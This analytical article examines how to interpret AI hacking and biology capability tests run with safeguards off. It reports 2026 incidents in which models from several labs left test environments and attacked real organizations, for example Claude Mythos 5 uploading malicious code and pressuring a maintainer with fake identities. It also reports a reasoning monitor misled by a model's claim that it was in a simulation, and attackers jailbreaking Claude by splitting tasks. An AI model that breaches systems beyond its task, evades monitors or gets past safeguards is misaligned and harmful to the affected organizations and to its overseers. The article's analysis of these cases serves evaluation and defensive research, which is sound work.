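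Anthropic also ran an exercise on a harmless counterpart to weapons work. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. This suggests that a model can make up for missing expertise, but the specialists noticed a technical trade-off that was missing from the model's output, and Anthropic found more generally that users without the right knowledge tended to carry the model's mistakes forward.

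Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, did better in a larger exercise of this kind. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from its system card. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". Anthropic decided the model had not reached CB-2.

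The time savings are estimates, and people are not always good at judging how much AI helps them. Over the eight weeks of the Cambridge trial, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The feasibility scores are better evidence for Anthropic's decision, because graders assessed what the teams had produced.

The public version of this model, Claude Fable 5.2, has strong biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos version. A mistake about CB-2 would therefore matter most if someone got around the safeguards or misused approved access.

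Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was probably below the threshold but doubted that this method would reveal a sudden change in advance. Each new model does a little better than the last, and Anthropic can point to the weaknesses that remain. If those weaknesses keep a model below CB-2, a new tool or a better way of working with the model could remove them quickly, perhaps after its release. Mowshowitz also wanted to know what score would have put Mythos 5.2 over the threshold. If Anthropic set that score before testing its next model, outsiders could at least check whether the company had kept to it.

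## What happened when tested models met real systems

During security tests in 2026, models from several companies attacked real organizations that were not involved in the tests. The models' own filters were off, but each target had whatever protections and defenders its owners had put in place, so the attacks provided an accidental check of hacking test results against the real world.

OpenAI made the first disclosure, on July 21. Its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The other disclosures soon followed.

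### AISI's test with an open internet connection

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine comparison of two cyber ranges in July. The institute ran one challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the models internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber filters. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

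AISI then found 19 unsanctioned actions (actions outside the test's intended scope) in ten of the runs. Nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
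| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs, but that is a poor estimate of how often it would do so in a fresh test. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. That agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused to approve it. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert. This is some evidence that active defenders matter, including unpaid ones.

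AISI had not told the models what was off limits, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to treat the task as having no legitimate solution. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Inside AI Policy, in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, that the behavior went beyond the assignment but "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions." Other observers asked why anyone was surprised that a model told to hack had hacked something. That objection concerns whether the model misbehaved and has little bearing on what it was able to do.

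### Break-ins during company tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cyber testing, and found nothing else as serious.

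Meta disclosed one break-in and Google disclosed three. These cases and Anthropic's four all occurred in tests run or built by Irregular, and in each case the models had internet access by mistake. Anthropic had told its models that they were offline.

The table covers the cases for which the companies or the press have described the target.

| Model | What it reached | Weakness in the target |
|---|---|---|
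| Claude Opus 4.7 | One company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data | Basic security failings |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's credentials and database | A malware scanner that trusted packages from a public software library |
| Anthropic research model | One company's internet-facing application | Credentials on an exposed page and a well-known type of web flaw |
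| Gemini, one run | A protected system at one company | A password that the model could guess |
| Gemini, two runs | Systems at two other companies | Login details left in public code repositories |
| Meta's model | A third-party service | A security vulnerability |

According to Anthropic, Claude used basic techniques in its first three incidents, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that did not require a login, and needed no complex vulnerabilities. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) describes the Google cases similarly. Meta, quoted in ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), compared its incident to the earlier ones but said it was still investigating.

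The damage varied widely. Google said Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public software library, and 15 real systems ran it before the library's own security system removed it about an hour later.

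Anthropic's research model also stopped when it concluded that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran the attempt from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

### What the break-ins are evidence of

The incidents show that some real organizations are easier to break into than the networks built to test AI. AISI's engineers spent months securing Zero Energy, while one of the companies that Gemini entered relied on a guessable password. A model that fails on a hardened test network can therefore still be dangerous to many businesses.

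The incidents also show that defenders can miss an attack completely. When Anthropic published its first account, it had contacted two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, long enough for an alert security team to respond. For organizations like these, a test range that nobody monitors may be fairly realistic.

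Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases. They became public because the models got in, and there is no list of real systems that the models attacked but failed to enter. The 141,006 runs can't be used to count those failures, because most of them never touched a real system.

Anthropic's research model comes closest to having a count of failures. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it compromised one company:

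1 ÷ 9,000 ≈ 0.0001, or about 0.01%

This is not an attack success rate, because scanning a system is different from seriously trying to break into it. But an attacker with no particular victim in mind needs only one weak target, and the model found one without help.

The cases are also less independent than they might seem from the number of companies. One evaluator's tests produced all of them except AISI's and OpenAI's. Anthropic and Google both had cases where a fictional target's name matched a real internet domain, so the two could involve the same company.

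The public couldn't use the models in these configurations. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, would have blocked its three main incidents. This is a good reason not to treat the break-ins as examples of what an ordinary customer could do. The finding is less reassuring about people who use downloadable models, which have no such filters, because guessing a password or finding an exposed login doesn't require the strongest model.

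The models were looking for a hidden piece of data to complete an exercise and had no reason to demand a ransom or shut anything down, so the harm they did is probably a poor guide to what a criminal would have done with the same access.

### When the test is the danger

Switching off the filters for these tests also removed a safeguard that protected real people from a capable attacker. Only the test environment remained to contain the model, and it failed to do so.

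Some kinds of better monitoring would have helped. Anthropic found that its new live monitors could reliably catch this behavior. But a monitor that read the model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning repeatedly stated that the model was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true.

Anthropic at first described the three incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but by September it had changed its mind. When its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 still attacked unless the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the problem, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even 30% is far too high for testers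 to rely on the model to stay within bounds.

AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. Staff have to justify access each time, and the institute is building finer controls over what a model can reach. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checking that each task can be solved within the rules. It has begun searching its older tests for similar behavior it may have missed.

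One drawback of these changes is that a model without internet access, like those on Zero Energy, has fewer resources than a real attacker. Some critics thought the institute should have cut the connection much earlier. Schneier was more sympathetic and called refusing to test at all "the stupidest thing to do," because attackers will use the models anyway.

### Flaws and attacks across the internet

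Data on whole populations of flaws and incidents is better evidence of whether attacks are becoming more common, because a few dramatic break-ins can't show an overall trend.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports figures from the security firm VulnCheck. By mid-November, the year's total had passed 100,000 vulnerabilities, more than double the total for 2025. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

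The steady percentage sounds reassuring, but 1.4% of a much larger total is a larger number. In round figures:

2025: 50,000 × 0.014 = 700

2026: 100,000 × 0.014 = 1,400

If the share really held steady, attackers exploited about twice as many flaws. They didn't necessarily break into twice as many organizations, because a flaw counts as exploited whether it has one victim or a thousand, and one flaw may affect millions of computers and another only a few. Attackers have had less time to use the flaws published this fall, so the share for 2026 could still rise.

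Attack counts were steadier for most of the year. In April, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne called the number of incidents "fairly steady", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’*. The agency had dealt with 204 "nationally significant" incidents as of its previous annual review. In September, Martin reported that the record rate of patching had not yet come with a comparable rise in attacks.

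On October 21, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in the programming language, which an estimated 70% of websites use. Word had leaked early, and many people expected attackers with AI to strike before websites installed the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

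The researcher had left those servers vulnerable on purpose, so the attacks were in a sense another test with defenses off. Their success confirmed that the flaws could be exploited and that someone was trying to exploit them. It did not show how the attackers would do against a website whose owners had installed the fix or restricted access, and five days is a short time to judge from.

### Attackers who use AI on purpose

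Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and got into a few of them. Anthropic believed the group was working for the Chinese state. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few important decisions. Claude sometimes reported finding credentials that turned out not to work.

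The campaign is useful evidence because the model's safeguards were on. The attackers got past them by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to be security testers. There is also a rough count of the targets, which is missing for the testing accidents. However, Anthropic's account is the main source for how much the AI did, and 2025 models were much worse at hacking than current ones.

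In June 2026, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) said in a joint statement that AI was already making intrusions more efficient, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026). The NCSC's November warning of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks is consistent with this, since the attackers were using familiar weaknesses.

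### The NCSC's outlook to 2028

The NCSC expects this to get worse. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that the agency, in its latest annual review, considers it "highly likely" that ransomware with AI-powered malware will hit British critical infrastructure by 2028. British intelligence assessments use "highly likely" for a probability of roughly 80 to 90%. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organization's data until it pays.

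Horne also warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. Horne attributed this to attackers now being able to find and exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a huge scale, not to AI inventing new kinds of attack. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly describes AI as unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. In June, Horne had said that attackers would probably use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

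This forecast depends on many organizations staying as poorly defended as the ones the models entered by accident, not on models defeating hardened networks like Zero Energy. The ransomware prediction is also fairly modest, because a single attack in which AI played even a small part would fulfill it.

### Why a quiet period is hard to interpret

Effective defenses may explain why there weren't more attacks in the summer of 2026, given how much models can do in tests. Software makers fixed flaws at a record rate, and large websites took precautions over PHP. If so, ordinary security work probably deserves most of the credit. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist whose argument Martin reported, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when an exploit works, and a failed attempt has few consequences. A defender's program may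 have no clear sign of success, and a mistake can take down the company's own systems.

Another possibility is that few people with access to the best models wanted to carry out mass attacks. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* quotes Horne as saying that hostile states were behind three-quarters of the past year's attacks on British critical infrastructure. A state that wants to spy on a power company, or keep secret access in case of a war, has good reason to avoid attention. Criminals may also see no need for advanced exploits while stolen passwords still earn them money.

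Attackers may have needed time. A gang has to learn new tools, choose victims and arrange a way to get paid, so attacks could rise months after a new ability appears. The NCSC has reported an increase since September, which gives this explanation some support.

The last possibility is that there were more attacks and nobody noticed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 break-ins a year and organizations detect a fifth of them. The next year the number doubles, but the attackers are quieter and organizations detect only a tenth:

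1,000 × 0.2 = 200

2,000 × 0.1 = 200

The official count would stay the same even if the real number doubled. The testing incidents make this a practical concern, because Anthropic took about seven months to find evidence of the January break-in in its own records.

These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What investigators would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Defenses are working | More attempts, but a smaller share that succeed |
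| Attackers lack a motive | Few attempts, even against easy targets |
| Attackers need more time | Attempts that rise some months after a new ability appears |
| Detection is poor | Break-ins from the quiet months that come to light later |

More than one of these explanations could be true at once, but better data would help separate them. Most published statistics count successful attacks that somebody noticed. Identical decoy servers left online for several years would show whether attempts were rising, regardless of how well real companies defended themselves. Records of how quickly organizations install patches would help show whether defense explained any difference between attempts and successes.

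To measure poor detection, investigators would need to record both when an attacker got in and when the victim found out. They could also inspect a random sample of organizations that had reported nothing. If 5% of those had an intruder, the official count would be missing many intrusions.

It would still be hard to tell how much of any increase was due to AI. AI companies can count the accounts they block for hacking, but a developer has no such record when someone runs a downloaded copy of its model. A login with a stolen password can look the same to the victim whether a person or a model entered it.

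## How to weigh a defenses-off result in a risk assessment

Attack statistics cannot yet show how much danger AI adds, so assessors also have to rely on capability tests. These tests differ in which defenses they left out and in which claims their results support.

| Test | What was missing | What stayed in place | Result | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox exploits (Claude Mythos Preview) | The process sandbox and other layers of protection | The script engine, with real flaws | Full control of the engine in 72.4% of trials | The model can reliably exploit a good flaw in the engine |
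| ExploitGym (Mythos Preview) | Model filters and standard target protections | A separate sandbox around the kernel tasks | 157 successes, of which 45 recurred with protections on | The protections stop many of the model's exploits but not all |
| The Last Ones (Mythos Preview) | Defenders, security tools and the first break-in | Logins and separate subnets | Complete takeover in 3 of 10 runs, later 6 of 10 | The model can sometimes take over a small, unmonitored network from inside |
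| Company range with an AI defender (Claude Opus 4.6) | The defender, in some runs | The network's own settings | 11 and 6 machines lost in two runs without a defender, 6 in one run with it | A defender may limit the damage, but three runs cannot show by how much |
| Zero Energy (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Cyber safeguards, defenders, users, cloud services, Credential Guard, recent updates and, by mistake, the outer defenses | Separate forests, protected traffic and endpoint protection | Success in 12 of 12 runs | Once inside, the model can find an unplanted route through a well-secured network |
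| Requests for proof-of-concept exploits (GPT-6 Astra) | Standard safeguards | Identity checks and monitoring | 92% completed, against 2.4% with standard safeguards | The safeguards withhold help that the model is able to give |
| Cambridge laboratory trial (mid-2025 models) | Model filters, the search for materials and the risk of arrest | Hands-on work by novices | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | Those models did not give novices a very large advantage in eight weeks |
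| Accidental break-ins (several companies' models) | Model filters | Whatever protections the owners had | Several break-ins, mostly by simple methods | Some real organizations are easier to enter than the test networks |

### Why failures are more informative than successes

Suppose testers run the same attack on the same target twice, once with a defense and once without it. If the defense only takes options away from the attacker, any attack that works with the defense on would also work with it off. The success rate with defenses off is therefore an upper limit:

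P(success with defenses on) ≤ P(success with defenses off)

A success rate measured with defenses off sets an upper limit on the rate to expect with them on, and that limit is very informative when it is low. Claude Opus 4.6 took full control in 0.8% of the standardized Firefox trials without the sandbox, so it should do no better than about 0.8% on the same flaws with the sandbox. Mythos Preview's 72.4% rules out very little, because its rate in a complete copy of Firefox could be anywhere from zero to 72.4%.

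A defenses-off test is a good first screen. If a model fails it, testers may not need to build a more expensive test with defenses on, but they do need to build one if the model succeeds.

A model's failure with defenses off is reassuring only if the testers drew out its full ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, did better on the Firefox test without the two most useful bugs, although having fewer options should never help a perfect attacker. A person steering it toward the other bugs might have found an ability that the test with all the bugs missed.

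The number of attempts matters too. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, using the usual 95% limit:

1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

That would be plenty for a criminal with many possible victims. After 250 failures, the limit falls to about 1.2%.

### When defenses add options

Defenses can add options for attackers as well as remove them. On one of the defended ranges, AI attackers used the defenders' management software to control other machines.

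Linux's user namespaces, which Wang and colleagues restricted in part of ExploitGym, are another example. They expose more of the kernel to an attacker who is already running a program on the computer, but browsers and other programs also use them to build sandboxes, which can protect the computer from threats such as a malicious web page.

A test network may also lack attack routes that a real company has. Zero Energy had no users, no cloud services and none of what Zorz calls "legacy clutter", the old systems that build up on real networks. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure there does not prove that it would fail against a large company with a security team. The company would differ from Zero Energy in much more than its defenses, so the test result would not be an upper limit on what the model could do against it.

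Sometimes removing a barrier makes a test more realistic. Many of the programs in ExploitGym originally came with sanitizers, debugging tools that stop a program at its first memory error. Developers rarely leave these in the versions they release, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the programs without them. They also made the standalone copy of V8 more realistic by removing some convenient functions, such as one for running system commands, because a web page in a real browser could not use them.

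### Risk as a chain of conditions

For one attempted attack, the chance of harm is roughly:

P(harm) = P(access) × P(success with defenses off, given access) × P(success with defenses on, given success with them off) × P(harm, given success)

"Access" means the attacker has a capable model that will help. The third term is the survival share that ExploitGym measured. An assessor multiplies the result by the number of attempts in a year to get the expected number of harmful attacks that year. The formula leaves out attacks that work only because of a defense, such as those that use the defenders' own software.

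Defenses-off tests mainly provide evidence about the second term. Evidence about access comes from tests of safeguards and from the spread of downloadable models. GPT-6 Astra refused most of the hacking prompts in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, but in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces jailbreaks that work on many different requests, even against the best-defended systems.

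Downloadable models have no company filters to get past. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that the leading ones were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this finding did not predict whether downloadable models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, testing a restricted model with its safeguards off may show several months ahead what anyone will be able to download.

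Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate a whole chain of this kind. They modeled nine types of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each type, they estimated the number of attackers, how often each would try, the chance of success and the financial damage. They assumed attackers had full access to the model's dangerous abilities, which amounts to setting the first term to 1.

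In Murray and colleagues' models, the AI of 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine cases, and no single factor explained most of the increase. Experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. The most uncertain quantities were therefore the ones that capability tests reveal least about. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but think that publishing them helps experts see where they disagree.

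### Why the terms cannot come from separate studies

Multiplying terms from different studies works only if each term describes the attackers, models and targets that got through the earlier steps, which is rarely the case.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people want to carry out an attack. Ten are skilled. Half of those can get a capable model to help them, and 40% of the people with such help succeed. Of the 90 unskilled people, only 2% can get help from the model, and 1% of those succeed. The average chance of access is 6.8%. If everyone had access, the average chance of success would be 4.9%. Multiplying the averages gives:

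0.068 × 0.049 ≈ 0.003

That is about one successful attacker in 300. But counting the two groups separately gives:

(10 × 0.5 × 0.4) + (90 × 0.02 × 0.01) ≈ 2

Two of the 100 succeed, about six times as many as the averages imply, because the people who get past the safeguards are mostly skilled and so more likely to succeed afterwards.

The other terms are connected too. Survival shares depend on the model, as ExploitGym showed, and progress depends on the target, so no single measure of improvement fits both easy and top-tier targets. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top tier.

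Counting a defense twice can make the risk estimate too low. Zero Energy had endpoint protection running, so its results already include whatever that software did to slow the models down. An assessor who lowered the success rate to account for endpoint protection would be counting it twice. Murray and colleagues sometimes did not model evading defenses as a separate step because their estimates for other steps already covered it.

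The chance of beating the defenses will also change over time. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a British government case study, describes work on using the latest models to defend public bodies. If that work succeeds, a chance measured today could be too high for the same attacking model next year. It could also be too low for organizations that do nothing while attackers improve.

### An example with repeated attempts

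A defender can matter even if an attacker is free to try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance p. If it fails, there is a chance d that the defenders catch the attacker and end the attack. Otherwise, the attacker makes another attempt. The chance of eventual success, S, is:

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives:

S = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)d)

The values of p and d in this table are illustrative, not measurements of any model or company.

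| Chance of success per attempt | Never caught (d = 0) | d = 0.2 | d = 0.5 | Always caught after a failure (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 100% | 68% | 46% | 30% |
| 80% | 100% | 95% | 89% | 80% |

With no defenders and unlimited attempts, even the weakest attacker eventually gets in, so an undefended test that allowed endless retries would give the same result for all three of these attackers. When defenders catch half of the failures, the strongest attacker is about nine times as likely to succeed as the weakest. Defenders are most effective against unreliable attackers, so a model that becomes more reliable could be much more dangerous even if it learns no new kind of attack.

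The 10% figure might reassure one company. But across 1,000 similar companies, the expected number of breaches would be:

1,000 × 0.095 ≈ 95

A government responsible for all the companies would have good reason to worry. If the companies shared a weakness, the expected number of successful attacks would be the same, but the outcome would be harder to predict, because nearly all the attacks might succeed through one unpatched flaw or be stopped by one software update.

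Defenders also do less to raise an attacker's costs than the table might suggest. If an attempt costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, and 5% of attempts succeed, then each success costs on average:

$168 ÷ 0.05 = $3,360

This calculation leaves out the detection rate because an attacker who gets caught at one company can spend the next $168 on another. Detection protects the individual company and uses up the attacker's targets faster, but it raises the computing cost of a breach only if targets run out or getting caught has other consequences, such as a lost account or an arrest.

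The example leaves out several complications. An attacker may learn from a failed attempt, which would increase p. Or there may be no way in, in which case more attempts won't help. Defenders might also catch an intruder before any harm occurs.

### Reasons to remove defenses

Companies have long paid security testers to run assumed-breach exercises, in which the testers start with an ordinary employee's access to the network and see how far they can get. The company knows that someone will eventually click on a malicious link, so it would rather spend the money on finding out what happens next. Giving an AI model a foothold at the start of a test makes sense for the same reason.

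Removing defenses is also essential to an inability argument, which *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines as an argument that a system "is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". A developer could include one in a safety case to show that a model is too weak to cause unacceptable harm.

One template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous capabilities starts with the easiest way the model could be dangerous, such as helping someone without technical skills attack critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice security specialist could. The developer chooses test tasks that represent that ability and shows that the model falls short on them, even after thorough attempts to draw out its best performance. If the model cannot manage the easiest dangerous scenario, harder ones are unlikely to be a concern.

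The argument can fail if the tasks are poor substitutes for a real attack. Goemans and colleagues point out that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly. A hostile government might also have private data on software flaws that it could use to train the model further. *Safety Cases* (2024) requires the model to fail the tasks even after its developers have trained it to do them. The testers also have to be about as good as real users at thinking of ways to cause harm.

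According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers in 2024 relied mainly on inability arguments to show that their models could not cause a catastrophe. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that these arguments would stop working as models improved. Developers would then have to show that dangerous abilities would not lead to unacceptable harm.

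For hacking, OpenAI reached that point no later than September 2026, when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical". Further tests with defenses off can help measure how much dangerous capability its safeguards must contain, but they can no longer show that the model is harmless. In biology, Anthropic still relies partly on an inability argument when it judges that Claude Mythos 5.2 cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new type of weapon.

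Early warning is another good reason to use defenses-off results. AISI spent longer building Zero Energy than OpenAI's models took to go from never solving it to always solving it. If officials had waited for a version with realistic defenders, their warning might have come after attackers had similar models. The NCSC instead responded on the day AISI published the result.

### Objections from election officials and medicine

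Election officials made the opposite case about voting machines. At DEFCON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas, organizers invited people to break into election equipment. In 2018 the National Association of Secretaries of State, many of whose members run their states' elections, objected that the event was a "pseudo environment" that did not reproduce the states' systems, networks or physical security (NASS, 2018). Participants had unlimited physical access to the machines, and the officials said most of the models were no longer in use.

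The organizers disputed the last point, saying that many states still used the machines, StateScoop reported. Anyone could check that claim. Physical access is a more serious objection, because a stranger could not normally take a voting machine apart on election day.

The officials also objected to attacks on copies of the websites that report results on election night. Those sites publish only preliminary results and are not connected to vote-counting equipment, so breaking into one could not change the outcome. This objection concerns the last term in the chain, the chance of harm given success. A false result on an official website could still do some harm by making people distrust the real one.

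The event nevertheless settled a narrower question, whether someone of ordinary technical skill could find and exploit the machines' flaws. People had doubted this, according to DEFCON's report on the 2017 conference. By the end, participants, some with little experience, had breached every piece of equipment in some way. The officials were right that this did not show how easily someone could change an election. But the machines had flaws that their makers needed to fix, however unrealistic the test conditions were.

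Medical researchers separate these questions more systematically. Efficacy means that a treatment works under ideal conditions, and effectiveness means that it works in ordinary care. *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* credits Schwartz and Lellouch with naming trials of efficacy "explanatory" and trials of effectiveness "pragmatic" in 1967.

*Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention* describes one of their examples. Patients take a drug for 30 days to make their cancer more sensitive to radiotherapy. In an explanatory trial, the comparison group also waits 30 days before radiotherapy, so any difference comes from the drug. In a pragmatic trial, the comparison group gets radiotherapy immediately, as it would in a hospital, so the result also includes the effect of the delay, which could outweigh the drug's benefit.

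A test without a sandbox or defenders is like an explanatory trial. It can isolate one ability, but it leaves out practical constraints, such as the time an attacker would spend avoiding detection. *Treatment Success in Cancer* says researchers expect much larger effects in explanatory trials than in pragmatic ones. But, as with ExploitGym's survival shares, there is no standard discount for converting an explanatory result into a pragmatic one.

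The comparison with medicine has limits. A doctor treats the patients who come in, while an attacker can look for the weakest targets, so a test on a typical network may underestimate how often attackers succeed. Safety testers also have more reason than drug regulators to act on a result obtained under ideal conditions, because regulators try to avoid approving a treatment that doesn't work, while testers try to avoid missing a dangerous model.

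### When leaving out a defense is fair

Whether a test can fairly leave out a defense depends on the claim. A claim that a model can't do something needs a test that makes the task easy for the model. Comparing two models with defenses off is also fair if both face the same conditions, as on Zero Energy, but the comparison covers only the skills the test requires. For example, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked much closer on ExploitGym with protections off than with them on.

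Leaving out an obstacle is also reasonable if the attackers being assessed can often get around it. Many criminals can buy stolen logins, so a foothold is a realistic starting point for them. Leaving out filters is likewise reasonable when attackers combine downloadable models with automated hacking frameworks. Martin reports that the NCSC named Artex, originally built for security testing, as the most prominent of these frameworks.

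A defenses-off test is misleading when the missing defense would change what the attacker has to do. If a defense blocked half of all attacks at random, an assessor could halve the success rate. But avoiding a security team takes patience and stealth, and escaping a sandbox takes different flaws from the ones used to get into it. The test doesn't measure those skills, so an assessor can't account for them by discounting the success rate.

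Judging a claim about protected systems by a test on unprotected ones is also misleading. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking refers to hardened targets. A well-run test with the targets' protections off could help show that a model is below that threshold, but it could not show that the model has reached it.

The best remedy is to rerun the test with the defenses on. If a defense only removes options, testers can focus on the tasks the model solved without it. For Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, that meant repeating 157 of the 898 tasks, or about 17%. Rerunning the same 157 tasks with defenses still off would show how many successes were due to luck. Testers should also repeat a sample of the failures, in case the model was unlucky or the defense created a new way in.

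Putting defenses back one at a time would be even more informative, because it would show which ones stop the exploit. If only memory randomization does, an attacker may need just one more flaw that reveals a memory address. The model is further from a working attack if several defenses would each stop the exploit.

### What testers should disclose

Testers should name every important defense that was missing, say whether they removed it deliberately, and list what remained. AISI's technical report on Zero Energy, as Zorz describes it, is a good example because it discloses even the router error and explains why Credential Guard was off. Testers should also name which layers of the model's own safeguards they removed, since "safeguards disabled" is too vague.

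Readers need to know where the model started, what counted as success, and how many attempts it made. Testers should report the typical time and cost before those of the best run. If most successes relied on the same flaw, they should report the number of different flaws the model used as well as the success rate.

Evaluators should also describe their elicitation, including the budget and whether the model was still improving when the budget ran out. Goemans and colleagues recommend giving this documentation to independent reviewers, along with transcripts of individual runs. Reviewers could also check for cheating, because a model that finds a shortcut to the answer may score highly without having the skill the test is meant to measure. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

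Testers can keep private any details that would help attackers, such as a working exploit for an unpatched flaw, and still disclose that the test had no sandbox or security team.

A checklist may not be enough by itself. Medical researchers have a tool for rating how explanatory or pragmatic a trial is, but *Differences between the real and the desired worlds* surveyed 844 randomized trials and found that none had used the tool's criteria. The survey scored each part of a trial's design from 0 to 10, with higher scores for conditions closer to ordinary care. AI testers could score target protections, defenders, model safeguards and the starting position in the same way, but they would probably need some pressure from regulators or publishers.

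The most important facts can fit in a few sentences, short enough to go next to the success rate instead of in a footnote. For the Firefox test, Anthropic could have written: "Mythos Preview took full control of Firefox's script engine in 181 of 250 trials. The browser's sandbox was absent, and nearly all the successes used the same two bugs. We have not run this test with the sandbox on."
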